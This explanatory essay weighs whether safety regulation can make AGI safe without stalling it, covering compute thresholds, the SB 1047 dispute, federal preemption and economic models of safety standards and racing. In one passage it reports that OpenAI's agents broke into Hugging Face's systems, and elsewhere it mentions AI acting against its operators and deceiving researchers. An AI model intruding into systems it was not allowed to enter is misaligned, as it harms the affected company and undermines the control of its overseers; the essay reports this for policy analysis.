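# Can regulation make AGI safe without stalling its development?

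## What is to be regulated, and what do "safe" and "stalled" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build one. Such a system might find cures for diseases years earlier than people would, but it might also act against the people who run it or help someone release a virus. Governments have begun to impose safety duties on the leading companies. Some people believe that any rule strict enough to matter would halt the research or drive away investors. Others think governments can reduce the danger without slowing development too much, and a third group would welcome a halt. These groups often argue about different things because "safe" and "stalled" each have several meanings.

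### AGI, frontier models and compute

Nobody has settled how good an AGI has to be, or at what. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires it to match the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match a well-educated adult, and tries to make that standard measurable. It scores AI systems on adapted human tests of ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5, then new, scored 57% overall and zero on storing long-term memories, though much stronger models have followed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and most others, arguing that human cognition is not general. That may be right, but it matters little for policy, because a system that can do what people do raises the same worries whether or not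 it is truly general.

Company leaders use the term even more loosely. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

A company could not tell in advance whether a law about "AGI" would cover its next product, so legislators have written rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identified them by compute. Compute means the chips and running time used to train, study or serve a model, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. FLOPS is a measure of speed, operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions 10²⁰ FLOPS as a figure that proposals cite for a large cluster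 of chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day and 10²⁶ in about eleven and a half days.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European Union presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is not among the most advanced; the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

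Although the worry is about what a model can do, there are practical reasons to base a regulatory threshold on the amount of computation used to train it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers can estimate compute before they build anything, accepted methods exist for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to verify the figure. But the report also notes that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and that compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model. It advises treating a threshold, if governments use one at all, as a simple first filter. Growth in training compute also makes a fixed threshold outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which means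 it grows tenfold about every twenty months. A threshold that caught only the largest model in one year would therefore catch many ordinary ones a few years later. Developers can also avoid a threshold by using any of the four techniques that *Beyond Training* (2026) lists for reaching frontier ability below it, which include reusing parts of existing models and spending more computation when the model answers instead of when it learns.

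Crossing a threshold may trigger a reporting requirement or a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. Those four would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI now does a good part of the research that produces more capable AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves the phrase for a system that designs its successor with no human help, and says "we are not there yet". At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Those company figures appear in *What if automating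 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who also calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster than today within about eighteen months, if research effort kept producing gains at the rate past data suggest and no other bottleneck appeared. At that speed, a bill that took two years to pass would be out of date by the time it became law.

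There are good reasons to discount some of this. Chan and colleagues themselves say that a shortage of compute for experiments might prevent the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that figure as probably too high. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regards the "intelligence explosion" as one of the promises of a financial boom. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that researchers remain split on both its likelihood and its dangers. But even a modest acceleration raises the stakes for everyone in the dispute, because the more progress happens in a month, the more a month's delay holds back and the riskier a month without safeguards becomes.

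### Five kinds of rule

Regulation of frontier models can mean anything from an online form to a ban. The main kinds differ in how much a developer may do without permission.

The lightest is a disclosure rule, which requires developers to publish safety plans or report incidents but gives nobody the power to block a model. Food law works this way when it requires manufacturers to print the sugar content on a cereal box but lets them sell the cereal. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure rule, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". But the bill also requires large developers to follow the plans they publish.

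A safety standard goes further by setting a minimum level of safety, and someone then tests or audits against it. For example, Underwriters Laboratories has long tested electrical goods against published standards. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, favors this model for AI testing and warns against copying the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose securities they graded and gave top marks to many bad mortgages before the financial crisis.

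An approval rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who may not train or release a model, depending on the rule, until an outside body accepts the evidence that it is safe. Similarly, an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the aviation authority has certified the design. For AI, it matters a great deal whether approval is required before training or only before release, because a model can't be tested until it has been trained. Evidence submitted before training has to come from the model's predecessors, smaller versions and the developer's plans.

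A speed limit restricts how fast AI capabilities may advance. It could be a waiting period or a cap on research compute. Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider another form, a limit on how much more capable systems may become within a set time. Similarly, doctors testing a new drug in people for the first time start with a low dose and wait for the results before raising it.

The strictest measure is a moratorium, which halts a kind of research for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld new funding from certain experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, wants the world to have the option of a verifiable global pause.

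This ranking is rough, because a three-month moratorium may slow a developer less than a two-year approval process, and an approval rule with a test that nobody can pass has the same effect as a moratorium. A rule's effect also depends on its wording. Lorica asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that cleans up a training pipeline, and doubts that such a ban would prohibit anything definite until someone answers that question.

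### What it means to assure safety

People who want assurance that AGI will be safe may want very different things. The least demanding request is for a rule that reduces the risk. Cutting a training system off from the live internet, which Lorica says OpenAI has done, probably reduces the risk, though nobody can say by how much.

A stricter standard requires evidence that the risk is below a stated number. Aviation authorities expect airliner makers to show that a catastrophic failure of any one system will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can rarely establish a rate that low. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes some 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out one in a million takes three million, under conditions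 that resemble real use. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, developers have to argue from design, safeguards and smaller failures. Such a structured argument, together with its evidence, is usually called a safety case.

AI governance does not yet have agreed numbers for acceptable risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage, but it does not set an acceptable probability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a good deal of Anthropic's private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was "low", though they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.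 That verdict may reassure people who want the risk reduced, but it does not put a number on the risk.

The most demanding sense of "safe" is proven safe. Mathematicians can prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires, and a computer can check every step. But the proof covers only what is in the specification. Nobody has yet precisely defined "causes no catastrophe" for a system that converses, writes software and acts on the internet, so a law that required proof now would amount to a moratorium.

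### What it means to stall research

"Stalled" is just as ambiguous. Research may stop, so that its results never arrive. It may be delayed, so that people go without the results for longer, and if the result is a medical advance, some could die waiting. It may move abroad, so that one country loses laboratories and tax revenue while the world's knowledge hardly changes. Or researchers may change subjects, for example from making models more capable to making them easier to control, or to smaller models that stay under a compute threshold. The number of frontier models released in one country would fall in all four cases, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

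People can agree on what a regulation did and still disagree about whether it stalled AI development. Suppose a country has five AI companies, each releasing a new frontier model every six months, and the government starts requiring an outside safety test before release. Two years later, four of the companies release a model every nine months, and the fifth has moved its laboratory abroad and kept its old schedule. Of the 1,000 researchers who stayed, 200 have switched from improving capabilities to testing for danger. Total investment has kept rising. An investor concludes that the rule has stalled AI, because each generation at home now takes 50% longer and a leading company has left. A safety official concludes that it has not, because development continues, investment is still growing, and 200 researchers are now studying a problem that used to be neglected. More data would not settle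 their disagreement, but it might help if each said which kind of stalling they cared about and how much of it they would accept for how much safety.

### Why the effect of a rule is hard to measure

Unlike in the invented case, where everyone knew what the test had changed, nobody knows what real AI laws have changed, because finding out requires a comparison with a world without those laws.

The laws are few and new. SB 53 dates from September 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a handful of companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each can do so only once or twice a year. So a year under a new law may yield a dozen or so training runs to observe.

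Economists would normally look for a natural experiment, comparing those a rule happened to cover with similar ones it did not, but frontier AI offers hardly any. The EU's duties bind any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so there are no obvious counterparts to the leading American developers that the rules leave out. Companies just below a compute threshold would make a natural comparison group, except that some have stayed there on purpose. The California legislature also noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what companies already do will appear to impose no burden, which is little evidence of the burden a law that requires more would impose.

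Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that Todd could measure. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that safety laws cause investment booms.

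Research speed is no easier to measure. METR spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If a law had slowed Anthropic by a tenth, the range would have been roughly 1.0 to 2.6. The two ranges overlap so much that no analyst could detect the law's effect, even though Anthropic would lose a full year of progress in ten. METR had far better access than most outsiders get, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as dataset size and training time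 for several of their largest systems.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this predicament an evidence dilemma, because governments may lock in bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. They see disclosure rules partly as a way out, since the reports would supply some of the missing data. Until those data exist, much of the evidence about the effects of stricter rules has to come from economic models and older industries such as drugs and cars, and anyone who uses it has to show that AI is similar enough for it to apply.

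## What is the argument that safety rules would halt AGI research?

Well before any frontier AI law took effect, AI companies, business groups and think tanks predicted that safety laws would cripple the industry. The full argument has four premises, though people who use it often state only one or two.

1. Safety rules add cost and delay. Every kind of rule does this to some extent, even a disclosure rule, because somebody has to write the documents.
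2. Uncertain liability frightens investors. This needs a rule that lets a court or official decide afterwards whether a developer was careful enough. A duty to file a form by a fixed date creates little doubt of that kind.
3. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose system is safe, so a duty to prove it is a ban. This needs an approval rule, or a safety standard that allows almost no risk.
4. Money and talent then leave. This needs a rule that a company can escape by moving, and somewhere better for it to go.

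Only the claim about proof leads to a halt by itself. Costs and liability reduce the profit from a model, but a company will usually carry on while enough profit remains. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion on a model and earn $1.3 billion from it. A rule that costs $50 million takes a sixth of the profit, and the company probably still builds the model. A rival that expects to earn only $1.02 billion for the same spending would now lose money, so it gives up. Moderate costs therefore end only the least profitable projects, which may slow research but doesn't halt it.

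Some versions of the argument also include claims that weaken it. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that regulation could strangle AI, but it also predicts that advanced AI will keep developing whatever Western governments enact. Both can be true only if research shrinks in the West and continues elsewhere, which means development would move rather than halt. The essay adds that large companies often welcome regulation because they can absorb costs that start-ups can't. That is a good reason to worry about competition, but it is evidence against a halt, since large companies train most frontier models.

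### Earlier versions

The dispute dates back to at least 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on scientists to give up research that might lead to dangerous robots, engineered organisms or nanotechnology. James Hughes, a sociologist, replied in *Relinquishment or Regulation* (2001) that governments should regulate such technologies, internationally where necessary, rather than ban them. John McGinnis, a law professor, was more sceptical of government restrictions, and argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that a ban or heavy regulation would fail because no country could verify that the others had stopped. Instead, he wanted the US government to fund research on AI that would be friendly to people.

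Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected these and many other proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). They treated regulating research and relinquishing it as separate options, and their regulation proposals included review boards, support for safety research, and international surveillance. According to the deterrence argument, however, strict enough regulation amounts to relinquishment.

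These writers had less reason to worry about investors because AI research was still cheap. The main doubt was whether anyone could enforce a rule, since a small team with ordinary computers might have carried on in secret. Frontier training now takes huge data centres and billions of dollars. Governments can find such projects more easily, but the projects also depend on investors, whom regulation may scare off.

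### What SB 1047 required

All four premises came up in the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as the California Legislature passed it, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with trade secrets and sensitive details removed. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required developers to undergo a yearly outside audit and report any safety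 incident within 72 hours.

This combined disclosure rules with a loosely worded safety standard, and did not require approval before release. A developer would have judged the risk itself, released the model, and sent the state its first statement of compliance up to 30 days later. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the law.

Earlier drafts came closer to demanding proof. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. By June this had become a "limited duty exemption", and developers had to decide whether they qualified before training began. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist, and claimed that it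 would prevent companies from training frontier models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* similarly objected that developers would have to guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse their models.

Committee staff at the California State Assembly agreed that the timing was confusing, and the committee's amendments removed the exemption. Even before those amendments, a developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities could still have trained its model. It would not have qualified for the exemption, so it would have had to follow the bill's other duties.

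The staff found a more serious problem with how the bill treated fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. The June draft held the original developer responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The staff doubted that any developer could vouch for a model after other people had retrained it that much. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models start to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, some 65 million times as many. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can manage this responsibility because it controls who fine-tunes the model. If a company lets anyone download its model, a strict duty to answer for later versions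 might well amount to a ban on publishing it, though not on training it. The claim that a duty to prove safety is a ban was therefore most plausible for open models.

In August, legislators softened the developers' duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in common law, and removed the criminal penalties for lying to the authorities, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). A doctor who takes reasonable care is not liable merely because the patient dies, and a developer could likewise have met the standard without guaranteeing a result. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would have to prove anything or prevent every harm.

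These changes weakened the premise about liability less than the premise about proof. No court had decided what reasonable care means for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. An investor can plan for sums like those, but SB 1047 also allowed damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. But a developer whose model killed people would probably face lawsuits under existing law too. To show that the bill would have frightened investors, its opponents needed to show that it made the total liability larger or harder to predict.

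### Would the industry have left California?

The boldest forecast came from the consultancy Encina Advisors, whose *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concluded that the bill would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industries to close or leave the state. CalChamber Alert reported this conclusion to the Chamber of Commerce's readers in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

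Encina listed what California had to lose, including 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies and $27.4 billion of start-up funding in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023. It also counted 111,259 jobs, but that figure is for a census category covering research in the physical, engineering and life sciences generally. It did not estimate how many companies would leave or what compliance would cost any of them. To show that these losses were likely, Encina needed evidence about how companies would respond to the bill, but it mainly argued that they would face uncertainty.

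Part of that uncertainty came from a misreading. Encina repeated questions from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about whether the $100 million threshold would include researchers' salaries or the purchase of data, but the June draft had already defined it as the cost of computing power at market prices. Encina also feared that start-ups would cross the threshold as computing power grew. But a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to be covered, so if that many operations came to cost less, a start-up could perform them and remain outside the law. R Street raised the opposite objection in its letter, that falling prices would let a later competitor escape duties that an earlier company had to bear. That objection fits the text better. Encina's figures suggest that few start-ups were near the threshold, because the $27.4 billion covered 803 deals, an average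 of $34 million each. The study appeared on 12 August, a few days before the last major amendments.

In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) made the more moderate prediction that the bill would slow innovation and cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The letter quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". But OpenAI objected mostly to California as the regulator. It wanted the federal government to set rules for frontier models, and a federal rule would give nobody a reason to move from San Francisco to Texas.

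Supporters replied that developers could not avoid the bill by moving. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument" because the bill would also cover companies based elsewhere that served Californians. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) called the fears of an exodus "contrived" and recalled that OpenAI had made a similar threat about the EU's AI Act without carrying it out. They added that most of the bill's requirements matched promises developers had already made to governments. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, decided that the amended bill was probably beneficial on balance and "presents a feasible compliance burden".

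The reply about geography is sound but incomplete. If a duty applies to anyone serving customers in California, a company can escape it only by giving up those customers, and few would abandon so large a market. But a developer that stays must still pay for the audits and face the lawsuits. Supporters therefore also had to show that those burdens were small, which is why the law's overlap with existing promises mattered more to their case than its reach.

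### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) gave different reasons from Encina's. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it didn't account for whether people were using a model in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

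Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might need to act alone. His complaint about small models points towards a broader law, and his complaint about basic functions towards a narrower one. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener remarked that the governor thought the bill both did not go far enough and went too far.

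Events soon supported one of Newsom's criticisms. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, its advanced reasoning model of January 2025, so the $100 million threshold would have missed it. They would let an agency revise such definitions because legislatures amend laws slowly, but they also see why SB 1047 fixed the sum in the statute, probably to reassure small companies. A threshold that an agency can change keeps up with the technology, but it leaves investors less certain about whom the law will cover.

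### The argument reaches Washington

President Trump sided with opponents of state AI laws in an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order states that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" for the country to win a race with its adversaries. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" ones and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also calls for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

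The order relies mainly on the premise about cost, arguing that a "patchwork" of fifty state regimes would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. The cost depends on whether the regimes conflict. A company can follow the strictest regime and do some extra paperwork for the rest if they differ only in strictness, but it cannot obey two states if one requires what the other forbids. The order singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which is not about catastrophic risk. The patchwork argument concerns the number of regulators, so one strict federal law would answer it as well as one lenient law. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard, but it also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure rule.

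Another complaint in the order is that state laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. Wiener had relied on that reach when he argued that companies could not escape SB 1047 by moving. If the courts took it away, companies would have more reason to move, and the prediction that they would leave a strict state would be more plausible.

Winter and Bullock accept that the federal government should eventually take the lead, but they think the problem of a patchwork of state laws is still almost entirely hypothetical. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They argue that if Congress overrode state laws before agreeing on a replacement, the country might have no rules for years. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

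By the autumn of 2026, some developers were asking for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the development of frontier AI, and OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal, according to White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, dismissed the proposal. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reports warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with the familiar reply that regulation could stifle innovation. The companies' support does not show that rules are harmless, because the largest companies may hope that their competitors will suffer more. But several leading developers are calling for a slower pace, so it is hard to claim that any rule would drive them out.

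The proposals had also become stricter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. Under a blocking power, a developer can release a model unless the government intervenes, so a model that nobody can prove safe or unsafe can still be released, whereas an approval rule would stop it. The premise about proof is therefore a much weaker objection to a blocking power, as long as the government has to justify using it.

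Lorica considered a related idea, that companies should evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. He thought it more workable than a ban on recursive self-improvement, but asked who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Until a law specifies this, developers can't tell whether its test will be easy or impossible to pass. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite among members of Congress for heavy-handed regulation. But any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, so he hoped for a light-touch compromise.

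### Could safety rules hold back safety research?

Another version of the argument is more troubling for people who favour regulation. It holds that the rules would obstruct the work that makes AI safer, partly because researchers need access to an advanced model to study how it deceives people or what goes on inside it. In a letter published by R Street, opponents of SB 1047 argued that open models have been essential to such research and that the bill would gradually phase out new ones near the frontier. Academics had similar concerns, and CalChamber Alert reports that researchers from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill.

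This objection is strong against some rules and weak against others. A moratorium on training would leave researchers studying older models, whose faults may differ from those of the next generation. A ban on open release would hurt university researchers much more than developers' own safety teams. But SB 1047 would have let a developer keep evaluating a model that was too dangerous to release, and it proposed a public computing cluster that academics could use. A disclosure rule may even help outside researchers by revealing tests and incidents that companies now keep private.

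The other reason is that careful developers comply first. Imagine that two companies are equally advanced when a new law requires three months of testing. The careful company does the tests, while the careless one skips them, releases its model three months earlier, and uses the revenue to hire some of its rival's researchers. The law has then put the careless company ahead.

The example assumes that the careless company can break the law without being punished. If the government enforces the law against both companies, each loses three months, and the careful company no longer falls behind for doing tests that it might have done anyway. Winter and Bullock similarly point out that a group of companies may write good voluntary standards but can't impose them on a company that refuses to join. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that governments can't enforce, including national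 rules when the careless company is in another country.

### Two opposed replies

People reject the deterrence argument for reasons that are hard to combine. Winter and Bullock deny that safety has to slow development much. They want governments to require reports and disclosures from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft. Taxpayers would pay most of the expense, and Winter and Bullock are willing to spend almost without limit because they think AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They expect the burden on developers to be negligible. They calculate that under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months.

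They oppose a licensing system that would permit only systems already proven safe. They think a strict version of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything not shown to be harmless, would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. So they agree that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, and deny only that governments need to impose that requirement now. They also doubt that officials can predict the technology well enough to write detailed rules in advance.

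The weakness of this reply is that information prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it. If the reports reveal that a company is about to release a model that could help someone make a virus, the government has to decide whether to stop the release, and the conflict between safety and speed returns. Winter and Bullock want officials to be ready for that decision, and they concede that substantive regulation may become necessary. Critics might answer that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency and that the powers they propose are mild. Their argument shows that there are probably useful measures that impose little burden, but not that such measures are enough.

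The opposite reply is that safety rules are supposed to slow development. Senator Scott Wiener has argued both ways, though about different measures. In 2024 his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* quoted him calling SB 1047 a "light touch" and promising that innovation and safety could go together. Two years later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he joined the lawmakers behind New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws in asking for a stronger measure. His office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes it as an agreement among the leading developers, with independent verification, to pace their work until safety research catches up.

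Someone who wants a slower pace can agree that rules add cost and delay, and even that investors will hesitate, without seeing this as an objection. But delay has its own drawbacks, and it reduces the danger only if people use the time well. If developers spend an extra six months learning how to control their models, the next generation may be safer, but if the rule keeps researchers away from the models they need to study, they may learn little in that time.

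## What do economic models predict when a safety rule is imposed?

Economists can model an AI industry with and without a safety rule. They specify what each company earns and risks, assume each company does what serves it best, and see how the companies' choices change under the rule. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, so these models can't predict how many months a real law would delay development. But they can show what would have to be true for a rule to make AI safer, or to stop companies from building it.

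### Minimum safety standards

AI products often pass through two companies. For example, a developer trains a general model, and a supplier turns it into a chatbot for hospital patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a government sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. In the paper's simplest model, the companies first agree how to divide the revenue. Then the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the supplier either makes it safer or leaves it alone. Customers pay more for a safer product, but a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

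Suppose that each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue and that the companies split the revenue evenly. Each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now the government requires the supplier to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 customers already get. This allows the developer to stop spending on safety. If the developer adds nothing, the supplier has to provide all 0.49 units itself. That costs the supplier 0.2401 out of its revenue of 0.245, and it goes ahead because a tiny profit is better than none. The developer collects its half of the revenue without spending anything, so it earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, while safety falls to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum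 of 0.38, the developer still earns slightly more by adding nothing, and the product ends up with a safety level of 0.38. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, if both companies receive a share of the revenue, there is always some weak safety minimum for the supplier that makes the finished product less safe. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't do this, because the finished product has to meet it. At worst, a minimum that high means nobody makes the product.

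This happens if the minimum is high enough. In the same example, the cheapest way to reach any level of safety is for each company to provide half of it. Suppose the government requires this split by setting a safety level for the finished product and a minimum for the developer of half that level. If the product's required level is 1.0, double the unregulated level, each company earns 0.25, a third more than without the rule. At 1.5, each earns the same as without it. Above 2.0, costs exceed revenue, so the companies abandon the product. The same kind of rule can therefore raise profits, leave them unchanged or halt development, depending on how strict it is.

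A safety rule can raise the companies' profits. They share the revenue, so each would like the other to spend more on safety, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so unless a law makes it binding. In simulations of almost 50,000 versions of the game, where the companies also chose how well the product performed, the rules that left both better off fell about equally on the two companies.

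This is a reason to be careful with laws that regulate only the uses of AI. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting, but a law that covered only the companies in those settings might let developers do less about safety. However, the economic model's units are arbitrary, so nobody can infer from it that a real standard could safely be two or three times as strict as current practice. It also assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety. A hospital might pay for a safer chatbot, but the victims of an engineered virus would mostly be people who had never bought the product.

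*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum safety requirement never backfires in a model where one developer sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents become rarer as the companies collect more data for safety training, though with diminishing returns. Each company adds to the developer's safety work until the model is as safe as the company wants. If the developer does more, the companies do less, but the total never falls. A required minimum makes the chatbots safer only if it is above the level the companies already want, and it never leads the developer to invest less.

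Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the hospital example, the companies fix their shares of the revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that skimps keeps its share. Tsoy's agencies negotiate their fees after the developer has done its safety work, so they can pay less for a less safe model. A safety rule is therefore more likely to backfire where a long-term deal fixes the companies' shares in advance.

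In Tsoy's model too, safety rules can drive companies away if they are strict enough. Competition already pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the developer may spend too little because it can't charge for all the benefit it creates. A moderate safety minimum for the developer can correct its underspending and raise the industry's profit. But a strict one reduces the participants' profits, and if profits fall far enough, the agencies may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Subsidies for safety work would raise both safety and profits, but at taxpayers' expense.

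Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves catastrophes out of the model, an omission that matters a great deal for AGI. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, so it has its own reason to prevent that. But if a company's model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage would far exceed anything the company could lose, so its own interest would justify only a fraction of the precautions everyone else would want.

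### How racing erodes safety

Companies competing to be first have another reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

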